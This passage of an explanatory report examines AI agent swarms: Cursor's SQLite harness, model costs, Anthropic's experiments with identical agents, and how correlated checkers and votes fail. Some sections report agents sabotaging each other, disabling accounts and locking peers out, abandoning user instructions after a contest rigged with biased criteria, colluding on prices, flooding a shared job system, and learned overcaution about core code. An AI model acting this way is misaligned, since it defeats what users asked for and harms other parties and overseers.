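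Files that many agents edited also grew too large, because each agent added a little and none was responsible for the total size. A long file takes more work to compare and merge, and more agents need to edit it at the same time. Workers can now flag such a file, and the harness then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller files.

The last failure was that agents were too cautious about changing core code. According to Lin, they have learned to leave it alone, even when it needs to change, from working on existing projects under human supervision. In a swarm, a fault in the core can force hundreds of agents to work around it. The new harness lets an agent make a focused change outside its own part of the code, with a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version no longer compiles, so each agent that runs into the error finds the comment and updates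 its own part.

This repair works only if the change causes a compiler error. The billing program's clash between universal and local time wouldn't cause one if both came in the same format. The agent that changed the date function could make the old code fail to compile by giving universal time its own data type. Otherwise, only a test or a careful reviewer would catch the mistake.

Cursor also replaced Git, the usual version-control software, because Git makes users wait for one another, which hardly matters to one developer but delays hundreds of agents. Lin reports that the new software peaks at about 1,000 commits per second. That peak can't be typical of the SQLite experiment, where even the old Grok run averaged only about nine commits per second.

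### Notes for later agents and different views for reviewers

Anything surprising an agent learns about the project is normally lost when the agent stops, so Cursor gave the agents a shared folder called the Field Guide. The agents decide what goes into it, and the harness puts its index into every new agent's context. The only rule is a limit on the number of lines, so agents have to drop less useful notes to make room. In the billing example, the agent that found the faulty date function could warn all later agents in one line, without knowing their names. Agents already running would not see the warning automatically. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no figures.

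Cursor gave some reviewers the worker's whole transcript, others only its output, and others only the codebase. It also tried reviewers with different models and personalities. No reviewer caught every error, but reviewers with different perspectives caught different errors, so using several together worked better.

A reviewer who reads a worker's transcript can see that the worker skipped a test, but is also exposed to the worker's arguments, which is why Friedman stopped using forks for review. A reviewer who sees only the code avoids this, but may not notice that the worker solved the wrong problem. Lin reports no detection rates, so it is unclear how much each kind of review added. He says that review cost much less than the work it checked, and he suspects that it contributed a lot to the quality of the results.

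### What the workers cost

The Decoder article *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the total cost of each mix of models. Cursor only informally graded the runs in which Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 filled both roles.

| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
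| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

The workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the run where Opus 4.8 planned for Composer 2.5. These figures compare two mixes of models rather than the two harnesses. Subtracting the worker costs from the totals leaves $1,192 and $928 for planning, so nearly all of the saving came from the workers.

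The Decoder attributes the gap almost entirely to Composer's lower price, but its own token counts suggest otherwise. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus mix 2.6 billion, a ratio of 5.7. If workers accounted for a similar share of the tokens in both runs, then

9,373 / 411 ≈ 23 ≈ 5.7 (more tokens) × 4 (higher price per token).

The price difference alone would therefore have made the GPT-5.5 workers about four times as expensive. The rest of the extra cost came from how many tokens they used, and it's unclear why they used so many.

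The choice of planner also affected the total cost. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used far fewer tokens, so its planning cost slightly less. Its workers, however, used several times as many tokens as the workers under Opus, perhaps because its plans left more for them to work out, and the whole run cost $895 more.

### A compiler and two ports

Anthropic had already shown in February 2026 that a small team of agents could finish a large program. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust and can compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor. It took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000.

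The outside checks were existing programs and tests. Compiling and running Linux is a pass-or-fail test, and Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* reports that the compiler also passed much of a notoriously difficult test suite for GCC, an established C compiler. Carlini used GCC as a reference to help the agents work in parallel. A trusted compiler can build most of a program while the new one builds a few files. If the program crashes, the fault is probably in those files, and different agents can investigate different ones.

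Carlini designed the setup in which the agents worked, but he did not write the compiler. *Link* (2026), a summary of his post, lists the harness, tests, environment and feedback among his contributions. He considered the tests crucial, and is quoted in *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* as warning that the verifier must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

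By July, a team had also used agents to rewrite most of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig into Rust. According to The Decoder, 64 instances of a prerelease version of Fable 5 wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. This shows how much code agents can write, but the article doesn't explain how the team checked the code or what people did during those 11 days, so it provides little evidence about supervision.

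Developers can usually check a port like this by running the old program's tests on the new one. *Grit* (Chacon, 2026) reports that agents rewrote all of Git in Rust and the result passes Git's entire existing test suite. Willison calls such suites "the cheat code" for projects of this kind.

### How much the harness explains

All four mixes did better under the new harness, and the choice of model mattered less. After four hours, the best and worst mixes were 66 percentage points apart under the old harness and only 12 under the new one. This suggests that the old harness failed mostly because its design kept the models from using abilities they already had. The agents' caution about core code also fits this reading. If that caution comes from training, as Lin believes, then giving agents permission to change core code removes an obstacle without making the model more capable.

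The models still had to be good enough. skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account that Opus models before 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites. All of Cursor's planners were newer than that, so the experiment shows what a harness can add once a model is capable enough. The experiment also has no single-agent baseline, because "GPT-5.5 alone" means a swarm in which every agent runs GPT-5.5. The two harnesses had the same amount of time but not a fixed number of tokens.

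Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells tools for running agents, and the cheapest mix uses its own model, Composer. SpaceX bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. Cursor also chose a task on which the old swarm had already struggled, which favours any replacement, and it reports no repeated runs. It had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it after what Lin calls "runaway spirals". Tuning the prompts for Sol would have been unfair to the other models, but omitting it leaves out of the results a case where the new harness went badly wrong.

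Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, found that Cursor's earlier browser, which the company had described as built from scratch, relied on existing components. A maintainer of Servo, one of the projects involved, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti". For the SQLite project, Cursor has published one codebase, but it comes from the run with Opus 4.8 in both roles, which was not one of the four runs Cursor formally scored. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) counts about 200,000 lines in it. Lin's figure of 4,645 lines for the mix with Composer covers only "engine code", a term he does not define, so the claim that the new harness produces much shorter programs is hard to check.

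The main result is probably real despite these concerns. A company with a commercial interest could make a small improvement look large, but selective reporting would not explain the difference between 70,000 conflicts in one run and fewer than 1,000 in another. Academic researchers have also tried changing how agents are organised while keeping the model fixed. In the system described in *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026), agents cannot start work that depends on another agent's result until a reviewer has accepted that result. *AutoSwarm* reports higher success rates for this system than for single agents and existing multi-agent frameworks, including on the Minecraft crafting tasks where every team in Kim and colleagues' experiment lost to a single agent.

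The objection about training data is harder to answer. SQLite's source code is public, and readers of OpenNET's *Клон SQLite на Rust, воссозданный AI на основе спецификаций* (2026), a Russian news item on the project, pointed out that the code had probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Withholding it during the run doesn't remove what the models learned from it. Both harnesses used the same models, so familiarity by itself doesn't explain the gap between them. But it may have helped the new harness more, because that harness relies heavily on its planners' decisions, and a planner whose model has learned how SQLite is organised can divide the work well from the start.

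The perfect scores also measure only whether queries return the right rows, and Lin gives no figures for speed. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* examined an unrelated AI-written version of SQLite that passed all its own tests but took about 20,000 times as long as the original to look up a single row. Cursor's published code has no protection against two programs changing the same database at once, and it lacks the standard interface through which most software uses SQLite.

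A fairer test of the harness would use a manual for a database that no model has seen, with hidden tests of correctness, speed and simultaneous use. But few companies have such a manual for their own software. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* argues that most product teams are still working out what to build, and that a swarm given the wrong specification will implement it quickly and at scale.

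## Anthropic's swarms of identical agents

Cursor's planners and workers had different jobs and sometimes ran on different models. In August 2026, Anthropic described experiments with much less structure. It started groups of agents from the same model, usually with the same prompt, and mostly left them to organise themselves. These experiments show more clearly what agents gain and lose by being copies.

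### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine, an identical prompt and access to a shared forum, and asked the agents to review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different sections of the projects' core code. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

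| Method | Tokens | Flaws found | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, core code | 6.5 million | 21 | 3.2 |
| Swarm, all code | 27 million | 266 | 9.9 |
| Swarm, core code only | 27 million | about 133 | about 4.9 |

The swarm found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but roughly half of them were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable without those flaws. The swarm found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 32 in the core code, compared with 21 for the independent agents. With counts this small, luck could explain much of the remaining gap.

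So a large part of the swarm's lead may have come from freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. That doesn't require teamwork, so independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well. But the core-only figure understates the swarm's rate within the core, because it leaves out half the flaws but counts every token, including those spent outside the core. If the swarm spent half its tokens outside the core, its rate within the core was still 9.9. Anthropic doesn't report how the tokens were split.

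In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) interprets the result as showing no real advantage per token. He points out that an agent can find a flaw confined to one piece of code by reading that piece, without help from other agents.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is why Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. The independent agents found nine flaws that the swarm missed. But if the swarm had kept finding flaws at the same rate, it would have found about 64 more with another 6.5 million tokens, so running it for longer looks like the better use of the money.

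The model also mattered. A swarm running on the weaker Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws. The agents in the Mythos swarm built their own tools and began to specialise in particular types of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated search eventually.

### Eighty agents building a game

When agents search for security flaws, one agent's miss does not spoil the others' searches, but in Anthropic's next task the agents depended on each other. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent again had its own machine and access to a forum, and the whole swarm shared one code repository. Anthropic ran the experiment with five models.

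It used two measures of cooperation. The first was the share of pull requests that the swarm had merged (accepted) by the end. A pull request is a proposal to add one agent's changes to the project's main version.

The second measure, code sharing, is about who wrote the files an agent worked on. If w is the fraction of a file that the agent wrote, then 1 − w is the fraction that others wrote. Anthropic averages this over the agent's files and gives more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger part:

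code sharing = sum of w × (1 − w) / sum of w.

An agent that wrote all of its files alone scores 0. One that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. If ten agents each write a tenth of every file, they all score 0.9. Anthropic reports the median agent's score.

In swarms of 80 agents, the two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests, about one per agent per hour, but merged few of them. The agents worked on the same files. Their requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of requests merged fell steeply as the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80.

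Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, largely because their agents hardly worked together. The median agent kept to files it had written almost entirely by itself, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five, had both a high merge rate and a fairly high level of code sharing.

The sharing score alone does not show whether a swarm worked well. Keeping agents to separate files is a normal precaution, and the agents in Cursor's old harness shared files constantly but mostly got in each other's way. A better test is whether the parts formed a good game, and in no case did they. The games did not run at human speed, had interfaces that were hard to understand and were very difficult to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste. The swarms also lacked an outside check, because no test suite measures whether a game is fun, and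 they had no equivalent of the SQLite manual specifying what to build. Anthropic reports no game by a single agent, so it is unclear whether using swarms made the games better or worse.

*CooperBench* (2026) does include such a baseline. In each of its more than 600 coding tasks, two agents add separate features to the same software. The features can be built independently but may conflict. On average, two agents working together had a success rate 30% lower than one agent building both features. These results are from January, before the release of Sonnet 5.

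### Eighteen agents, one name

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another swarm, each agent had to build something impressive. Although they could have talked to each other first, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

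The agents don't have to copy each other for this to happen. As the first section explained, a model's weights and context determine the probability of each next token. Suppose the branch name takes four tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 88%. The whole name then has a probability of

0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.60,

and 30 agents drawing separately will choose it 18 times on average. Thirty programmers would bring different habits and earlier projects to the choice. Thirty new agents with the same prompt have no such differences, and a separate virtual machine does not supply any, because nothing in it bears on what to call a branch.

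Random sampling adds less variety than one might expect. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked models 100 open-ended questions 50 times each and used another model to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that this threshold is less demanding than it seems, because two answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, also exceed it in 20–32% of cases just by answering the same question. Pairs of answers in the original study still exceeded it two to three times as often as these pairs.

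Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them included a river. They note that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and that nobody has measured how varied human answers to the same prompt would be. Anthropic likewise reports no human comparison for its claim that agents behave much more alike than people do. The claim is plausible, but duplicated work uses up a swarm's compute whether or not people would have duplicated it too.

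Being identical hurts agents most when they act simultaneously or compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, although asking this often might be reasonable for a single agent. Agents also played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. They settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment.

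Anthropic also had three to eight agents set prices as competing sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. This is weaker evidence about copies, since sellers with different habits could also see that a price war would hurt them all.

### Facts that only one agent has

Identical agents can still be useful to each other if they know different things. Anthropic tested this with hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists devised in the 1980s. Everyone in a group receives shared facts that favour a wrong choice, but each member also receives private facts that together show the right one.

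*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that one town has hotels with supplies, that another has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill, so the hill looks like the worst choice. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The other two have facts that together rule out the tunnel to the second town. The hill, which can also be reached by a driveway, is the only safe choice.

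Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two investments, and ran 400 trials per model. After discussion, most of the group voted for the right option in about 85% of trials with Mythos 5, but in only 17–36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. If all four agents had guessed at random, at least three would have picked the right option in 5 cases out of 16, or 31%. For most models, then, the groups did little or no better after discussion than they would have by guessing.

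Using copies makes this problem worse, because four copies given the same shared facts will probably lean towards the same wrong option from the start, while four people might weigh those facts differently and disagree. The agent with the decisive fact then sees three others who seem to confirm its first impression. Because the copies' errors are correlated, their apparent consensus is worth little more than one opinion.

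Li and colleagues found a similar gap in 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups scored 30.1% on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. To find out why, they changed how the groups talked on 18 of the tasks.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
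| Each agent shares one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then all vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent first posts everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents failed mainly because they didn't bring up the facts, not because they reasoned poorly. The last row shows that they reached the right answer once they had all the facts in front of them. Asking them to share everything helped less. On a smaller set of three tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's score to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

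For these older models, the failure came mostly from the design of the discussion, because a fixed order removed most of it. Posting everything works when each agent has a handful of facts, but an agent that has read 100,000 tokens of code cannot post them all. It has to judge which fact would surprise the others. People are also bad at this. *Consilience* (2026) reports that a review of human studies found that groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on private ones. On three of Li and colleagues' tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion.

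### What newer models do better

Anthropic's models have improved at merging their work, and two other experiments also found progress. In one, an agent had to make a series of decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could discover this only by noticing that the reports contradicted each other. Newer models generally did better. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

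This makes Mythos 5's success at pooling facts more convincing. An agent that believed every message would do well when a colleague has a surprising private fact but badly when a scout lies. Mythos 5 did well at both, so it is probably better at judging which messages to believe.

The other experiment gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew about the others. Their instructions differed in only one line, but sharing weights evidently didn't make them cooperate. Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work, for example by disabling their accounts. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others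 out.

The agents' truces did not always give users what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The Rust agent had proposed criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust.

Two of the improvements each appeared in only one model. Sonnet 5 combined shared files with a high merge rate, and Mythos 5 was good at pooling facts. Anthropic says that pooling improves with intelligence, but a jump from at most 36% to 85% is not a steady trend. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group. The difference may come from training, but Anthropic does not explain it.

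The games stayed poor with every model. Anthropic does not report that newer models make more varied choices, and there is no strong reason to expect them to, because a better model may assign a higher probability to the best option and so choose it more often. That would help with a calculation, where every copy should give the same answer, but not when thirty agents each need a different project.

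### Making the copies different

The simplest remedy is to give each copy a different starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Opus 4.6 that worked on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Anthropic suggested a different, deliberately vague direction to each agent, and the nine reached 0.97 in five days. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, or just under 0.69.

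Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured how the ideas narrowed. They sorted the agents' ideas into eleven types of method and calculated the entropy,

H = −sum of p × log₂ p,

where p is the fraction of agents using each type. Nine agents with nine types give 3.2 bits, and nine with the same type give 0. The entropy soon fell in the team without suggestions, even though its agents could read each other's findings on a forum. It stayed higher in the other team. There was only one team of each kind, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the suggestions cost almost nothing. More detailed guidance backfired. When Anthropic prescribed the order of work, the agents made much less progress.

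Giving every copy the same instruction to be original is less effective. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several such prompts, including one that told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. Among answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. If all the copies avoid the obvious answer in the same way, they may settle on the same alternative.

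Using different models changes the weights as well. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined three small models on seven sets of questions. They also gave some agents personas, such as a mathematician or a careful logician.

| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% |
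| One model, different personas | 8 with voting, 12 with debate | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Personas alone raised the best accuracy by only half a point, although they look more useful in the middle column. Using different models helped much more. However, the figure for identical agents is an average over three teams, one for each model, so a mixed team could beat it without beating a team made up only of the best model. In a few trials, Kim and colleagues compared mixed teams with teams using only the stronger model, and the centralised mixed teams did worse.

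Models from different companies also share many habits. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from three companies' models, and the river metaphor dominated them. A second model may therefore be more useful as a reviewer than as another worker, because a reviewer can be worse at the work as long as it misses different mistakes. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family because when one copy starts to misbehave in a given situation, the others are likely to follow.

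The evidence for assigned roles is the weakest. Anthropic tried one prompt for the game that specified teams for programming, art and testing, and another that made one agent the chief executive, but neither made much difference compared with its basic prompt. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to dissent, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that teams without a hierarchy did better at reasoning tasks, and that diversity among members often reduced accuracy.

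*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) suggests that such conflicting results may depend on how strong the models are. In 25,000 tasks with eight models, agents that worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 14% better than agents under a central coordinator. With weaker models, rigid structure worked better.

Roles seemed to help Cursor, but dividing agents into planners and workers also changed what each agent read. Anthropic used role prompts to tell agents which team to join or whom to obey, but the agents otherwise had the same information.

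## Picking the right answer from many attempts

When copies of an agent all attempt the same task, they don't have to divide the work or merge their results. Only one attempt needs to succeed, and the hard part is identifying which one did.

### Ten thousand attempts at one problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much models that are weak by current standards can solve through repeated attempts alone. Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets, which covered school maths, harder maths (MATH), problems written for a proof checker, and programming contests. On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, an agent running on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made 250 attempts at each repair to real software. All attempts at a problem used the same prompt and ran separately.

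Coverage rose steadily on all five sets. On the software repairs, it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Google's small Gemma 2B solved 0.02% of the contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

The RepliBench formula for ten attempts works for any number k of independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

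coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that is right one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12.

Measured coverage grows more slowly than this because p differs from problem to problem. If the DeepSeek agent had had a 15.9% chance on every repair, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. If it had always solved the same sixth of the repairs and never the rest, its average would have been nearly the same, but extra attempts would have solved no more. Its actual results fell between these two cases.

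Repeated attempts can also be cheap. Five attempts at every repair with DeepSeek cost $10.80 and solved 29.6% of the problems, while one attempt at each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. But these figures count a problem as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's hidden tests, and someone with a new bug would have to write such tests first. Benchmark tests can also be wrong. For 11.3% of the software problems, the same code could pass on one run and fail on another, and for 35 of 122 contest problems, solutions known to be correct failed the tests.

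### Why more votes stop helping

There was no such program for the maths word problems, so Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: taking the most common one, taking the one scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and taking a vote weighted by those scores. The table gives the results for the smaller Llama 3 on MATH, using the selection method that improved most.

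| Attempts per problem | Right answer among them | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% |

Making a hundred times as many attempts raised the success rate by less than a percentage point. Suppose the right answer turns up in 10% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%. The right answer may win a vote among a handful of attempts by luck, but among 10,000 it gets about 1,000 votes to the wrong answer's 3,000 and almost certainly loses. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, in general, the accuracy of voting approaches a limit that depends only on the model's probability of producing each answer. Weighting the votes with a reward model that is better than random raises this limit but does not remove it.

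Votes among different models can fail in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers goes too far, because 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time if each question had four options. Their mistakes do show that they were not guessing, since the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

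### What one checker adds

Suppose the billing program has no tests, and many agents each write a complete repair that has a 10% chance of being right. A checker, perhaps another copy of the model, accepts 90% of right repairs and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 repairs.

| Repairs that remain | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 900 | 10% |
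| Accepted by one checker | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Accepted by three independent checkers | 73 | 7 | 91% |
| Accepted by three checkers that always err together | 90 | 180 | 33% |

Two-thirds of the accepted repairs are wrong because wrong repairs outnumbered right ones nine to one before checking. With three independent checkers, all three accept a wrong repair only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, but they still accept a right one 73% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing.

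More attempts do not change these percentages. Twenty thousand repairs would give the owner more accepted ones than twenty, but each would still have a one-in-three chance of being right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, build their measure of a checker on this fact:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

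In the example, this is 33% − 10%, or 23 percentage points. They tested the measure on 144 pairs of models, in which one model made up to ten attempts, stopping when the other accepted an answer. The measure predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

The formula also shows which of a checker's errors is more useful to reduce. If the checker in the example accepted every right repair instead of 90%, the share of accepted repairs that are right would rise only from 33% to 36%. If it still accepted 90% of right repairs but accepted 10% of wrong ones instead of 20%, the share would rise to 50%.

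The checker's accuracy matters most on the hardest problems. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and only one wrong answer in 1,000. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones. The problems that need the most attempts are those where right answers are rarest, so they also need a checker that almost never accepts a wrong one. A formal proof checker comes close to this, but a language model judging answers usually does not.

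### A hundred checkers that count as three

Most panels of checkers lie between full independence and perfect agreement. If each checker's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error of n checkers has variance

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For m independent checkers the variance would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of checkers,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

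| Checkers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred checkers count as about three, and adding more can never raise that above 1 / 0.3 = 3.3. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish described it in 1965. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula applies to averages of standardised errors, and directly to raw errors only if every checker's errors have the same variance. It therefore doesn't give the reliability of a unanimous verdict, so we can't put "3.3 checkers" into the earlier calculation and expect more than 91%.

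*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. On the 319 sentence pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would be wrong 0.02% of the time.

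Changing the prompt or the sampling randomness made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Ambiguous questions may explain some of the correlation, since 100 people often disagreed about these sentences too. But on the sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli did not test code review, where the correlation could differ.

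*SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar figures for 21 judges of e-commerce data, which were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so the formula gives a maximum of 1.9 effective judges if all come from one family and 2.9 if each comes from a different family. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one did beat each of its members. A panel of correlated judges can therefore still be better than a single judge, but the votes of this one should not be counted as 21 independent votes.

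Voting also depends on whether models that are wrong give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the second (13% expected by chance). More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even if they came from different companies. Better models may therefore leave a swarm with fewer errors, but those that remain will be harder for another model to catch.

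Wrong answer keys probably explain some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same answer, which could be a shared misconception or a sign that the key is wrong. In the school maths set that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues used, the larger Llama 3 failed all 10,000 attempts on only one problem, and that problem's official answer turned out to be wrong.

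### Models that check their own work

The simplest way to check an answer is to have the agent that wrote it review it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again, without telling them whether they had been right. GPT-4 first solved 95.5% of 200 school maths problems. Its score fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the official answers to stop it from changing correct ones, its score rose to 97.5%.

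Before review, GPT-4 had 191 right answers and nine wrong ones. A review that changes just 5% of the right answers to wrong ones loses more than it could gain by correcting all nine errors. Strong models therefore benefit only from a very accurate review.

Having several copies discuss their answers did not avoid the problem. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, got 83.0% of the full problem set right, while a majority vote over nine separate attempts got 88.2%.

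These results are for models from 2023, and reasoning models now do much of this checking before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Alibaba's Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and the older Qwen2.5. Searching for phrases doesn't show whether the checks were any good, but the results fit with their finding that a separate round of self-checking gained the reasoning models almost nothing. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cautions that such comparisons test one more revision on top of the model's earlier reasoning, so they do not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

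Part of the older failure came from models not using an ability they had. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error in either the user's text or the model's own, with everything else unchanged. Fourteen non-reasoning models often corrected the user's error but missed the identical one in their own text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. By this report's definitions, this is mostly a design limit, and reasoning models, which produce "wait" unprompted, have presumably overcome much of it.

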